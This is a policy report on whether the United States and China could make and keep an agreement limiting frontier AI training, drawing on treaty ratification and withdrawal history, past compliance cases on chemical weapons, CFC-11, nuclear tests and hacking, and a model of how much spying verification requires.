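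A president may not be free to choose the legal form of an agreement. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars agreements that limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes a law. Nobody has settled whether a frontier model counts as an armament. The act would probably apply to a limit on military AI, but it might not apply to a limit on commercial training runs alone.

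A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, so even with the support of all 56 Democrats in the new Senate, it would need 11 Republicans. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) found it hard to imagine any arms control deal that a significant faction in Congress would not oppose.

Senators whose votes are needed for a treaty can also ask for something in return. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that presidents with a reputation as doves must concede more to win approval, often by funding weapons that the treaty does not cover. The Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities while it sought votes for New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia. A dovish president might similarly have to promise more money for military AI to get an AI treaty approved. Trump could perhaps win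 approval with fewer concessions, because few Republicans would accuse him of being soft on China.

### How presidents leave

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, by 88 votes to 2. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 without asking the Senate, and the treaty ended for the United States the following June. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a judge dismissed the case.

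The change of party was only part of the reason Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace*, North Korea's improving missiles had made the treaty's limits increasingly unworkable for Washington. Russia pulled out of START II, another nuclear treaty, the day after the American withdrawal took effect. New Paradigms Forum considers the wider damage modest because START II was already failing. An AI agreement between two countries would face the same outside pressure if laboratories in a third country began to catch up.

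The Iran nuclear deal had much weaker protection against a change of president. Obama chose a political understanding because he could not get a treaty through the Senate, where 58 members tried to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. In March 2015, before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Their warning proved correct in May 2018, when Trump withdrew from the deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

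The United States and China both joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, but by different routes. China's legislature ratified it, while Obama joined on presidential authority alone. He and Xi then submitted their documents together in Hangzhou. China has stayed in the agreement since, but the United States has left twice. Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, though the agreement's rules delayed it until November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office in 2021. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

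That January Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the parent treaty on climate change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Senate approval therefore protects a treaty much less than the difficulty of winning it suggests. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president may end a treaty alone. It came closest in 1979, when Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which was one of the conditions for recognising Beijing. The justices dismissed the case without settling the question.

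Congress can try to stop a president from leaving an agreement unilaterally. A law passed in December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could write the same rule for an AI agreement, but it might not bind a president in practice. In 2020 Trump's first administration left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a recent law required. Government lawyers argued that the law was unconstitutional.

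A US law limiting training runs would probably last longer than an international agreement to limit them. A president who left the agreement would still have to get Congress to repeal the law, or decline to enforce it and risk a lawsuit.

Some American promises have outlasted many leaders. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It lasted until 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after Russia had deployed a missile that violated it. Kieninger notes that the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles covered by the treaty by June 1991, so a later leader who wanted them back would have had to build them again. A pause in AI training would be easier to reverse, because the chips would remain in place and a laboratory could restart within days.

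### How China commits, and how it backs out

China's rules for making international agreements come mainly from its constitution and a 1990 law on treaty procedure. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify treaties and "important agreements", including any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council approves most lesser agreements, and ministries can make minor ones and register them. A hotline would probably need approval only from a ministry or the State Council, while a binding halt would almost certainly need ratification by the Standing Committee.

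On paper, leaving a treaty is harder in China than in the United States. China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to abrogate treaties as well as ratify them, so leaving requires the same body's approval as joining. But the Standing Committee follows the party's leaders, so its legal veto adds no constraint in practice, much like that of the loyal Senate in Tsebelis's theory.

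The Standing Committee has used this power at least once on a major security treaty. In April 1979 it decided not to extend China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which was due to expire the next year. The two countries had fought on their border ten years earlier, so the alliance had long since stopped working in practice.

Unlike the US under Trump, China rarely withdraws from agreements formally. More often it stays in an agreement and changes what it does or how it interprets the terms. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, China under Deng Xiaoping promised Britain that it would preserve Hong Kong's freedoms and way of life for 50 years from 1997. In 2017, under Xi, a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. Three years later, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Britain considers China to be in continuing breach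 of the declaration, which China denies.

Xi has also departed from his own assurances. He said at the White House in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. China later installed missiles there. Beijing calls them necessary defences, and Xi's wording left some room for argument about whether they broke his assurance.

The closest parallels to the Super Intelligence Dialogue are official channels that China has cut off. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight of them, including talks between military commanders and cooperation on climate change. Several resumed after Xi met Biden in November 2023. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Even a hotline is vulnerable because, as Weisiger points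 out, the more Americans stress its importance, the more resolve China can show by refusing to answer.

China has kept at least one security promise since 1964, when it first tested a nuclear weapon and pledged never to use one first. Every leader since has repeated the pledge. It needed no treaty. It also required little beyond what China already wanted to do while its arsenal was small, and no outsider can verify it.

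An American withdrawal is public and usually comes with months of notice, so China would know when to restart its own training. If China followed its habit of formally staying in an agreement while quietly reinterpreting its limits, Washington might spend months arguing about whether anything had changed.

The trade war shows that both governments can reverse course under the same leader. In 2025, Trump and Xi raised tariffs until trade nearly stopped, agreed to a truce, accused each other of breaking it, and agreed to another in Busan that October. A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026) described the Chinese as exhausted by the unpredictability and still unsure what Washington wanted.

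### Can instability help?

Jane Vaynman, a political scientist who advised the State Department on arms control from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political turnover can help rivals reach agreements, despite the problems described above. She focuses on political volatility, meaning domestic changes that might shift a country's foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass unrest.

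A government has no reason to sign an agreement if it is sure its rival will cheat, and may not need one if it is sure its rival will cooperate, because it can rely on informal restraint. Volatility makes governments less certain in both cases. Vaynman expects that governments that had relied on an informal understanding will "hedge" by writing it down and adding light monitoring, such as exchanges of reports, and that those that had anticipated deception may "risk" an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

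The invented scores used earlier to compare restraint with pressing on can illustrate the second path. A government that scored 0 for holding back alone needed to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back too. Suppose monitoring is now good enough to raise that score to 3, leaving aside what the monitoring costs. The confidence needed falls to one-third. A government that sees a 10% chance of the rival holding back will refuse an agreement with or without monitoring. If upheaval in the rival's capital raises that estimate to 40%, the government will still reject an unmonitored agreement but will accept a monitored one, even though it thinks the rival is more likely to press on than to hold back.

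Vaynman tested the theory on a new dataset of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes such agreements only slightly more common than wars between states. An earlier version of the research, Vaynman (2014), covered agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. The effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations, as the theory predicts. For the book, Vaynman compared pairs of states with and without agreements, using separate statistical models for whether they signed and how much monitoring they chose.

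These results cover only whether agreements get signed, so they do not show that agreements signed in unstable times last. Two of the book's own cases give reason to doubt it. India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration in February 1999, after changes of government in both countries, and were fighting in Kargil within months. The Iran nuclear deal followed the election of a new Iranian president, then collapsed after a newly elected American president withdrew from it. Unrest may also lead to agreements in a simpler way than Vaynman proposes. A government facing riots over food prices may want to spend less on weapons, in which case it has actually become a better partner and its rival's uncertainty matters less.

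The INF Treaty is Vaynman's most detailed case. The first talks began in 1981, with each side expecting the other to reject its proposals, and collapsed in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and replaced much of the Soviet foreign policy leadership. When American officials met President Ronald Reagan on 10 September 1987, they were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate, and how much verification to demand as a result. Soviet officials had doubts too, and in late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections. The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987, agreeing to station inspectors on each other's territory.

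Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. Another explanation is that Gorbachev wanted it more than his predecessors had. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call the treaty "hugely unequal" and show that it was what Gorbachev could salvage from a far more ambitious plan to abolish nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, but no treaty followed. Vaynman reasonably treats Gorbachev's arrival as a different kind of change, but this means that what the new leader wanted mattered, as well as the uncertainty he created.

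The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostility usually makes arms control fail, and that agreements become possible only after hostility eases. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that a new leader may bring friendlier policies, but that only a change in a rival's governing institutions should end the rivalry. The INF case can support either view, since American officials saw relations improving but argued about whether the improvement would last.

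### American elections and Chinese succession

If Vaynman is right, US elections should regularly give China openings. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 was one, because it changed what Congress might demand of Trump. The 2028 presidential election will be a much bigger one. But an election creates uncertainty only if Beijing thinks the result could matter. Chinese officials who believe both parties want to hold China back will learn little from a change of president.

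The last three decades of American elections have not been encouraging. CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) reports that several administrations have tried to start arms control negotiations with China. In October 2020, the Carnegie Endowment thought Beijing's suspicion of Trump's sincerity was unlikely to change soon. Biden replaced Trump three months later, which should have made Beijing less certain, but no arms control agreement followed beyond the promise about human control of nuclear weapons at the end of Biden's term. One pair of countries cannot refute an average effect, but this report is about that pair.

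Elections also affect what a sitting government signs. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* uses a model to show why leaders seeking re-election may prefer a treaty that might not be kept. If only one candidate would honour it, voters who like the treaty have a reason to choose that candidate. Trump cannot run in 2028, but either party's candidate could campaign on keeping guardrails that the other might drop. In the model in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, whatever the first government signs becomes the starting point for talks with the next. The prospect of an election can then make a deal easier or harder to reach, depending on how far apart the governments' and voters' preferences are. China might accept modest terms from Trump if it expected a tougher successor, or wait if it expected a more generous one.

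China offers fewer openings, and their timing can't be predicted. The party congress due in autumn 2027 could give Xi a fourth term or produce an heir. The purge of senior generals might count as volatility because it is a large change among the elite, but Washington could also read it as proof that policy will stay exactly as Xi wants it. His eventual departure would create far more uncertainty than an American election. Vaynman's reasoning suggests that the United States might then accept a heavily monitored agreement that it would refuse today. But the succession would also endanger any agreement Xi had already made, according to Leeds, Mattes and Vogel's reasoning, particularly if his successor relied on different supporters.

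An opportunity for an agreement may also pass before negotiators can conclude one. Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty 33 months after taking power. At that pace, a US president who took office in January 2029 would sign an AI agreement in October 2031, about a year before the next presidential election.

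## What do treaties that both countries joined show about compliance?

If the United States and China sign an AI agreement, each government will have to guess whether the other is keeping it. Studies of alliances show how democracies and autocracies behave on average, but the two countries' conduct under rules they have both accepted is more direct evidence. Three of the four cases in this section are treaties, on chemical weapons, ozone-depleting gases and nuclear tests. The fourth is a political promise about commercial hacking that Xi Jinping and Barack Obama made in 2015.

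### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Its members must destroy any chemical weapons they have and never make more. They must also open their chemical industries to inspection, because many ingredients of mustard gas and nerve agents also go into ordinary products such as ink and pesticides. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set quantities report to their own government, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the sites.

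China's cabinet issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The US Congress didn't pass its implementing law until October 1998, as part of a huge budget bill, and the United States submitted the required declaration on its chemical industry in 2000, about three years late.

Congress also wrote two exceptions into American law. The first lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty lets members cover equipment and restrict inspectors' movements to protect secrets, but it doesn't let them refuse an inspection outright, so a president who did would break the treaty while obeying American law. No president is publicly known to have used this veto. China seems to have no published equivalent, but its leaders would hardly need one to refuse an inspection.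 The second exception bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside US territory, so a suspicious government would have to trust an analysis done in America.

The Supreme Court narrowed the same law in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals at the home of a close friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law, which makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon and defines the term very broadly. All nine justices agreed to overturn the conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly said it meant to reach a local assault that a state would normally prosecute. The other three thought the law covered Bond's conduct but that the Constitution did not allow Congress to criminalize it.

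*Bond* would probably not stop Congress from limiting AI training. Frontier developers do business across state and national borders, so Congress could regulate them without relying on a treaty. But companies would challenge a vague law, and American courts can narrow it after the president has promised a foreign government broader limits.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs the export controls on AI chips, helps companies prepare for inspection by giving them advice based on earlier inspections. Each plant drafts and presents its own opening briefing to the inspectors. In China, a joint body of 17 agencies coordinates the work, the industry ministry runs the central office, and provinces and some cities have their own offices, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical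 Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Both governments have therefore made private companies report to a foreign inspectorate.

OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) also lists the United States and China among the 72 of 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that met the March 2026 deadline. China's 2023 declaration covered 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28% of the world total. By April 2023, China had received 621 inspections, though 146 of these concerned weapons that Japanese troops had abandoned there during the Second World War. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) put the total at 710 by March 2025. The Chinese government says every inspection has confirmed its compliance.

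These visits cover only a small part of the industry. OPCW (2025) reported 200 industrial inspections worldwide in 2024, and China's figures imply that about 5,000 sites are open to inspection. At that rate, each site would be inspected once every 25 years on average, although inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals.

The clearest failure under the Chemical Weapons Convention was the United States' delay in destroying its stockpile. It had declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which it was supposed to destroy by 2007, or by 2012 with the longest extension available. It finished on 7 July 2023. People living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado had objected to incinerators, and Congress made the army develop other methods. The other members knew about the delay because the United States reported it and OPCW inspectors were watching the destruction.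 In 2011 they let the work continue with extra reporting. Giving local residents a say slowed the destruction, but the same political openness made it easy for other governments to believe that the United States was late and not cheating.

Suspicions about China are much harder to resolve. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) records that American diplomats raised concerns in November 2024 about Chinese interest in toxins and in drugs that could serve as weapons. Routine inspectors go to declared sites, and a military laboratory doing such research might not be declared. The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice, but no government has ever requested one.

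In 1993, the United States insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before a search in Saudi Arabia found none. US officials may remember that episode. A challenge inspection that found nothing would be similarly embarrassing, and China could demand one in return.

Both governments have also at times resisted an independent inspectorate. In 2002, the United States led the campaign that removed the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. China voted in 2018 against letting the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and then voted against its budget for five years because the budget paid for that work.

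The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries have also joined, has no inspections to settle doubts about compliance. The State Department believes that China ran an offensive biological programme until at least the late 1980s, with production at sites in Beijing and Lingbao. China has filed a voluntary report every year since 1989 and has never mentioned either site. American officials have raised these doubts since 1993 and still say they can't tell whether China eliminated the programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies and its defence research.

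### CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to stop producing it by 1996 and developing countries, including China, to stop by 2010. The United States carried out its part mainly through the Clean Air Act, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to ration production. China issued national regulations and closed its CFC factories with help from an international fund that has paid it more than $1 billion.

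Companies in both countries broke the rules on CFCs. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, largely to refill car air conditioners, and federal prosecutors won convictions against dozens of them. The Chinese violations were larger and began later, and they were discovered because the gas drifted abroad.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in May 2018 that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, give or take 5,000, when they should have been falling. The data pointed roughly towards eastern Asia. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues narrowed this down in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), in four steps:

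1. Instruments on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma measured the gas many times a day.
2. The scientists separated short spikes from the steady global background.
3. Weather models traced the air in each spike back to the places it had crossed.
4. Four separate teams' models then worked out which pattern of emissions on the ground would best reproduce the measurements.

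They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes (one standard deviation). This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The stations could detect emissions only from a region with about 35% of China's population, so the rest of the global rise could have come from elsewhere in China or from countries that no station covered well.

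The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the measurements could not identify the companies, and that other investigators had already linked Chinese foam makers to the banned gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found 18 companies in ten provinces that admitted using it, mainly because it was cheaper than legal substitutes. One company told the agency that local officials phoned before inspections so that the factory could shut.

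China's environment ministry responded with an enforcement campaign in 2018. Officials visited more than 1,100 foam companies and closed illegal production sites, but seized only about 30 tonnes of CFC-11, a tiny fraction of what the air measurements implied. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang convicted a company that had bought about 850 tonnes. It fined the company 700,000 yuan (roughly $100,000) and sentenced its manager to ten months in prison, the first prison sentence for such an offence.

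Emissions still fell quickly. By 2019 the same region was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year (±1,000), 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–2017 and below the level before the violations began. The scientists who measured the fall thought it had probably come in time to avoid any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. However, foam traps the gas and releases it slowly, so eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and much of that will still leak out.

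International exposure probably helped, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. Emissions of two related gases, which manufacturers may release when they make CFC-11, fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, so production may have begun to fall in 2017, before Montzka's findings came out. Provincial crackdowns on pollution were closing many small chemical plants at the time.

Nothing suggests that China's central government ordered or wanted these violations. It had already banned the gas and gained nothing from a few thousand tonnes of cheap foam. The government did not know what Chinese companies were doing, or had not looked hard enough, until foreign scientists told it.

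### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. The United States and China signed it on 24 September 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them, including these two, have not. International law still obliges countries that have signed a treaty not to undermine its purpose. Both governments have said they stopped testing, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996.

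President Bill Clinton needed 67 Senate votes to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but on 13 October 1999 only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against. Opponents doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests, and that it could detect small tests in China or Russia. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, lists both objections. Party politics also mattered. Republican leaders had left the treaty in committee for two years, then scheduled a vote at short notice and held it even though 62 senators had asked them to postpone it.

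Neither country has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. US senators blocked it, while China's legislature has had it since about 2000 and has not voted on it. The delay in China must be the choice of a few party leaders, and many analysts think they are waiting for the United States. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) says that China supports the test-ban treaty's early entry into force, has always kept its moratorium on nuclear testing, and has been the second-largest contributor to the monitoring system since 2020. China has built ten of its 11 monitoring stations, and six of them had been certified by the end of August 2025.

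On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test ban. A 2019 US government report had said only that China had "probably" carried out multiple tests or experiments the year before. DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to reduce the shock to the surrounding rock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis".

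The treaty's monitoring organisation already runs more than 300 stations and laboratories, and it detected all six tests that North Korea announced. But *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the organisation can reliably identify explosions only above about 500 tons, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The organisation first said that it had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test on that day. Eleven days later it said that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both too weak for it to determine the cause with confidence (CTBTO, 2026).

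Other experts disagree about how much this evidence can show. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that studies earthquakes and explosions, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or a natural earthquake, and would neither confirm nor refute the American claim. SWP takes the accusation more seriously, noting that a blast in a cavern, followed by the cavern's collapse, would produce two signals. The State Department estimates the apparent yield at 10 tons. Setting off a blast in a rock cavern can reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tons, which SWP considers too large for the experiments the treaty permits.

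That calculation assumes decoupling, which the United States hasn't yet proved. Without decoupling, the event was only a 10-ton explosion, if it was an explosion. The two locations that CTBTO published are about 60 kilometres apart, too far for a blast and a collapse in the same cavern, although location errors for such weak events can be large. The accusation is plausible, because China has done far fewer tests than the United States and has more to learn from new ones, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

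An on-site inspection could look for tunnels, debris and traces of radioactive gas. The treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force, and both governments are helping to prevent that. China and Russia also declined an invitation from the Biden administration to observe work at the American test site in Nevada.

The two governments kept talking after the accusation. American officials have described mid-level talks with China about testing and the size of its arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association, and *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the talks were continuing in September. The United States is also trying to improve its detection of nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October that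 the country had recently blown up a tunnel with ordinary explosives to imitate a decoupled nuclear test.

### The promise about commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not prohibit ordinary espionage, so China could still steal fighter jet designs for its air force, but not to help an aircraft maker win customers.

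The promise was not legally binding and did not provide for inspections. The two governments set up regular meetings between law enforcement ministers and a hotline for problems with cybercrime cases. Washington had other means of pressure. It had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before the summit US officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

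*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, has the best-known figures. It examined 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked in China's interests. About 60 were active in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, before Xi made his promise in late 2015, which suggests that the promise didn't cause it.

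Several things could have caused the earlier decline:

- The American indictments and threats of sanctions may have raised the price of hacking before Xi made any promise.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption in them, which would have made it riskier for military hackers to sell stolen secrets on the side.
- Hackers may have become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, mostly among its own customers, and it noted that the remaining groups were more focused and still successful.

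These explanations are compatible, and the promise may have helped keep the numbers low after they fell. Some hacking continued, however. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that it had blocked attacks on American technology and drug companies by groups it linked to China. The first attack came the day after the announcement.

American officials later concluded that China had violated the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the National Security Agency, said that Chinese hacking had dropped sharply after the agreement but had since gone well beyond its limits. The following month, the Justice Department charged two men with hacking, saying they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies and from firms that managed other companies' networks. China denied the charges. By then the two countries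 were in a trade war, so Xi had less to lose from annoying Washington.

Either country could dispute whether a given theft broke the promise, because that depended on the hackers' purpose. An investigator who traced stolen files to an office in Tianjin would still have to show that someone there meant to help a company. An AI agreement that prohibited "misuse" or "dangerous" training would have the same weakness.

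### Why good records can mislead

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the classic warning about such evidence in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Governments keep most of their treaties, but this may be because most treaties require little that governments did not already intend to do. Downs and colleagues measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper agreements make cheating more tempting and so need stronger enforcement.

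A high compliance rate can overstate how well a treaty restrains the governments that are tempted to break it. Suppose 100 governments sign a ban on a weapon and 95 comply. If 90 of the 100 never wanted the weapon, half of the ten that did want it cheated.

Jana von Stein tested this idea in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), using an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict certain payments abroad. Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions afterwards. Von Stein pointed out that the IMF encouraged governments to accept it only when they looked ready to comply. Most of the rule's apparent effect disappeared when she used a statistical model that estimated both which governments would accept it and what they did later. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that the effect remained when they compared countries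 that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not. Selection therefore explains some of the good compliance record, but scholars disagree about how much.

Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that states sometimes sign agreements they don't plan to keep. The Soviet Union, for example, built a radar that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, then negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before it had settled the complaint about the radar. They also argue that an agreement can be worth keeping after a violation if it still provides information. The Soviet case shows that a violation need not end cooperation, but a government that has stopped its own AI training will want more than information if its rival has not stopped.

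In three of the four cases here, the United States promised roughly what it had already decided to do. In 1985, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The country stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,054 tests. A directive that Obama issued in 2014 already barred American spies from stealing trade secrets to help American companies. The American record therefore gives little evidence of how a president would behave under a rule that harmed American interests.

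China had more to give up in some cases. It had done only 45 nuclear tests, the last less than two months before it signed the test ban. Its companies had been profiting from stolen designs, and its industry was still expanding when it agreed to phase out CFCs. A simple count of violations may therefore make China look less reliable, compared with the United States, than it is, though having more to give up does not excuse cheating. Under a ceiling on AI training, the United States could have more to give up, since most of the burden would fall on American companies.

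### Which case is most like AI?

| Case | Who has to change their behaviour | Permitted uses of the same technology | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Armed forces and thousands of companies | Very common | Little without inspections or spies |
| CFC-11 | Mostly companies | Few, once substitutes exist | Large emissions, after a delay |
| Nuclear tests | Governments | Almost none | Explosions above about 500 tons, and some smaller ones |
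| Commercial hacking | Spies, soldiers and their contractors | Ordinary espionage | Some intrusions, but rarely the motive |

The chemical weapons treaty is the closest match for a limit on AI training. In both cases, private companies own most of the equipment and use it almost entirely for legitimate purposes. Governments have to make those companies report activity above a set threshold, and outsiders would struggle to tell from a distance whether a plant or data centre was making something prohibited. The largest AI data centres are far fewer than the world's 5,000 inspectable chemical sites, so inspectors could visit each one much more often if governments let them in.

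The chemical treaty has been easier to keep working than an AI treaty would be, for two reasons. First, its list of chemicals can stay useful for decades, while a compute threshold would need revising far more often. Members first added to the list in 2019, after Russian agents had used a Novichok nerve agent in England. Second, neither the United States nor China has much military use for poison gas, since both have nuclear weapons and modern conventional forces, but both badly want better AI. The test ban and the hacking promise better show how the two countries behave when cheating would bring a real advantage. In both cases, the United States has accused China of cheating but has not been able to settle the matter.

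The CFC-11 case best illustrates a different danger, that companies will break a limit their own government wants to keep. It is also the most encouraging case, because foreign scientists could prove the violation without entering China, and emissions then fell within about two years. They could do so because the gas drifted to a Korean island, where it could be measured, but AI training releases no such gas. Even with that advantage, the scientists needed about five years to find the new emissions and another year to trace them. The delay did limited harm because the ozone layer recovers over decades, but a developer can train a frontier model in a few months, long before an investigation that slow would find the violation.

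## What can each side see of the other, and what would inspections expose?

Unlike a CFC-11 factory, an AI training run puts nothing in the air for foreign scientists to measure. A government that wants to know what its rival is training has to rely on spies, satellites and published information, or persuade the rival to admit inspectors. Inspectors would see more, but they might also learn things that would help their own country in an arms race. A government that fears this may keep them out even if it is complying with an agreement.

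Coe and Vaynman (2019) named this problem the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Their mathematical model shows when rivals can rely on spying alone and when they would need inspections that one of them cannot safely accept.

### How good does spying have to be?

In the model, state A watches state B, which might secretly arm. For AI, arming would mean secretly training a model above an agreed limit. B can promise not to do so, and A can reward it with a better share of whatever the two are arguing over. If A has only its own intelligence to rely on, a deal is possible when

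δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| τ (tau) | Chance per period that A detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded | To be worked out |
| λ (lambda) | Chance per period that an attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| δ (delta) | Value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| k | What one period's attempt costs B | 0.1 |
| W | What B can expect from then on, once it has armed | 11 |
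| V | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it has armed | 5 |
| S | What the deal saves the two states together, compared with a collapse | 1.5 |

The two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, which has a present value of 20 when δ is 0.95. Suppose that without a deal, an arms race would leave A with 13.5 and B with 5. The race would waste the remaining 1.5, so S is 1.5.

The right side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt costs 0.1 and has a one-in-ten chance of making B better off by 6, so the temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.47. (B would also want to arm if there were no deal, as Coe and Vaynman require, because 0.57 is more than 0.1.)

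The left side is what B risks losing. A can offer B at most S for good behaviour, and can take the reward away only if it finds out that B cheated. A finds out if the attempt succeeds, because B is assumed to show off its new power, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. With these numbers the left side is 1.425 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.47 when τ is about 0.26.

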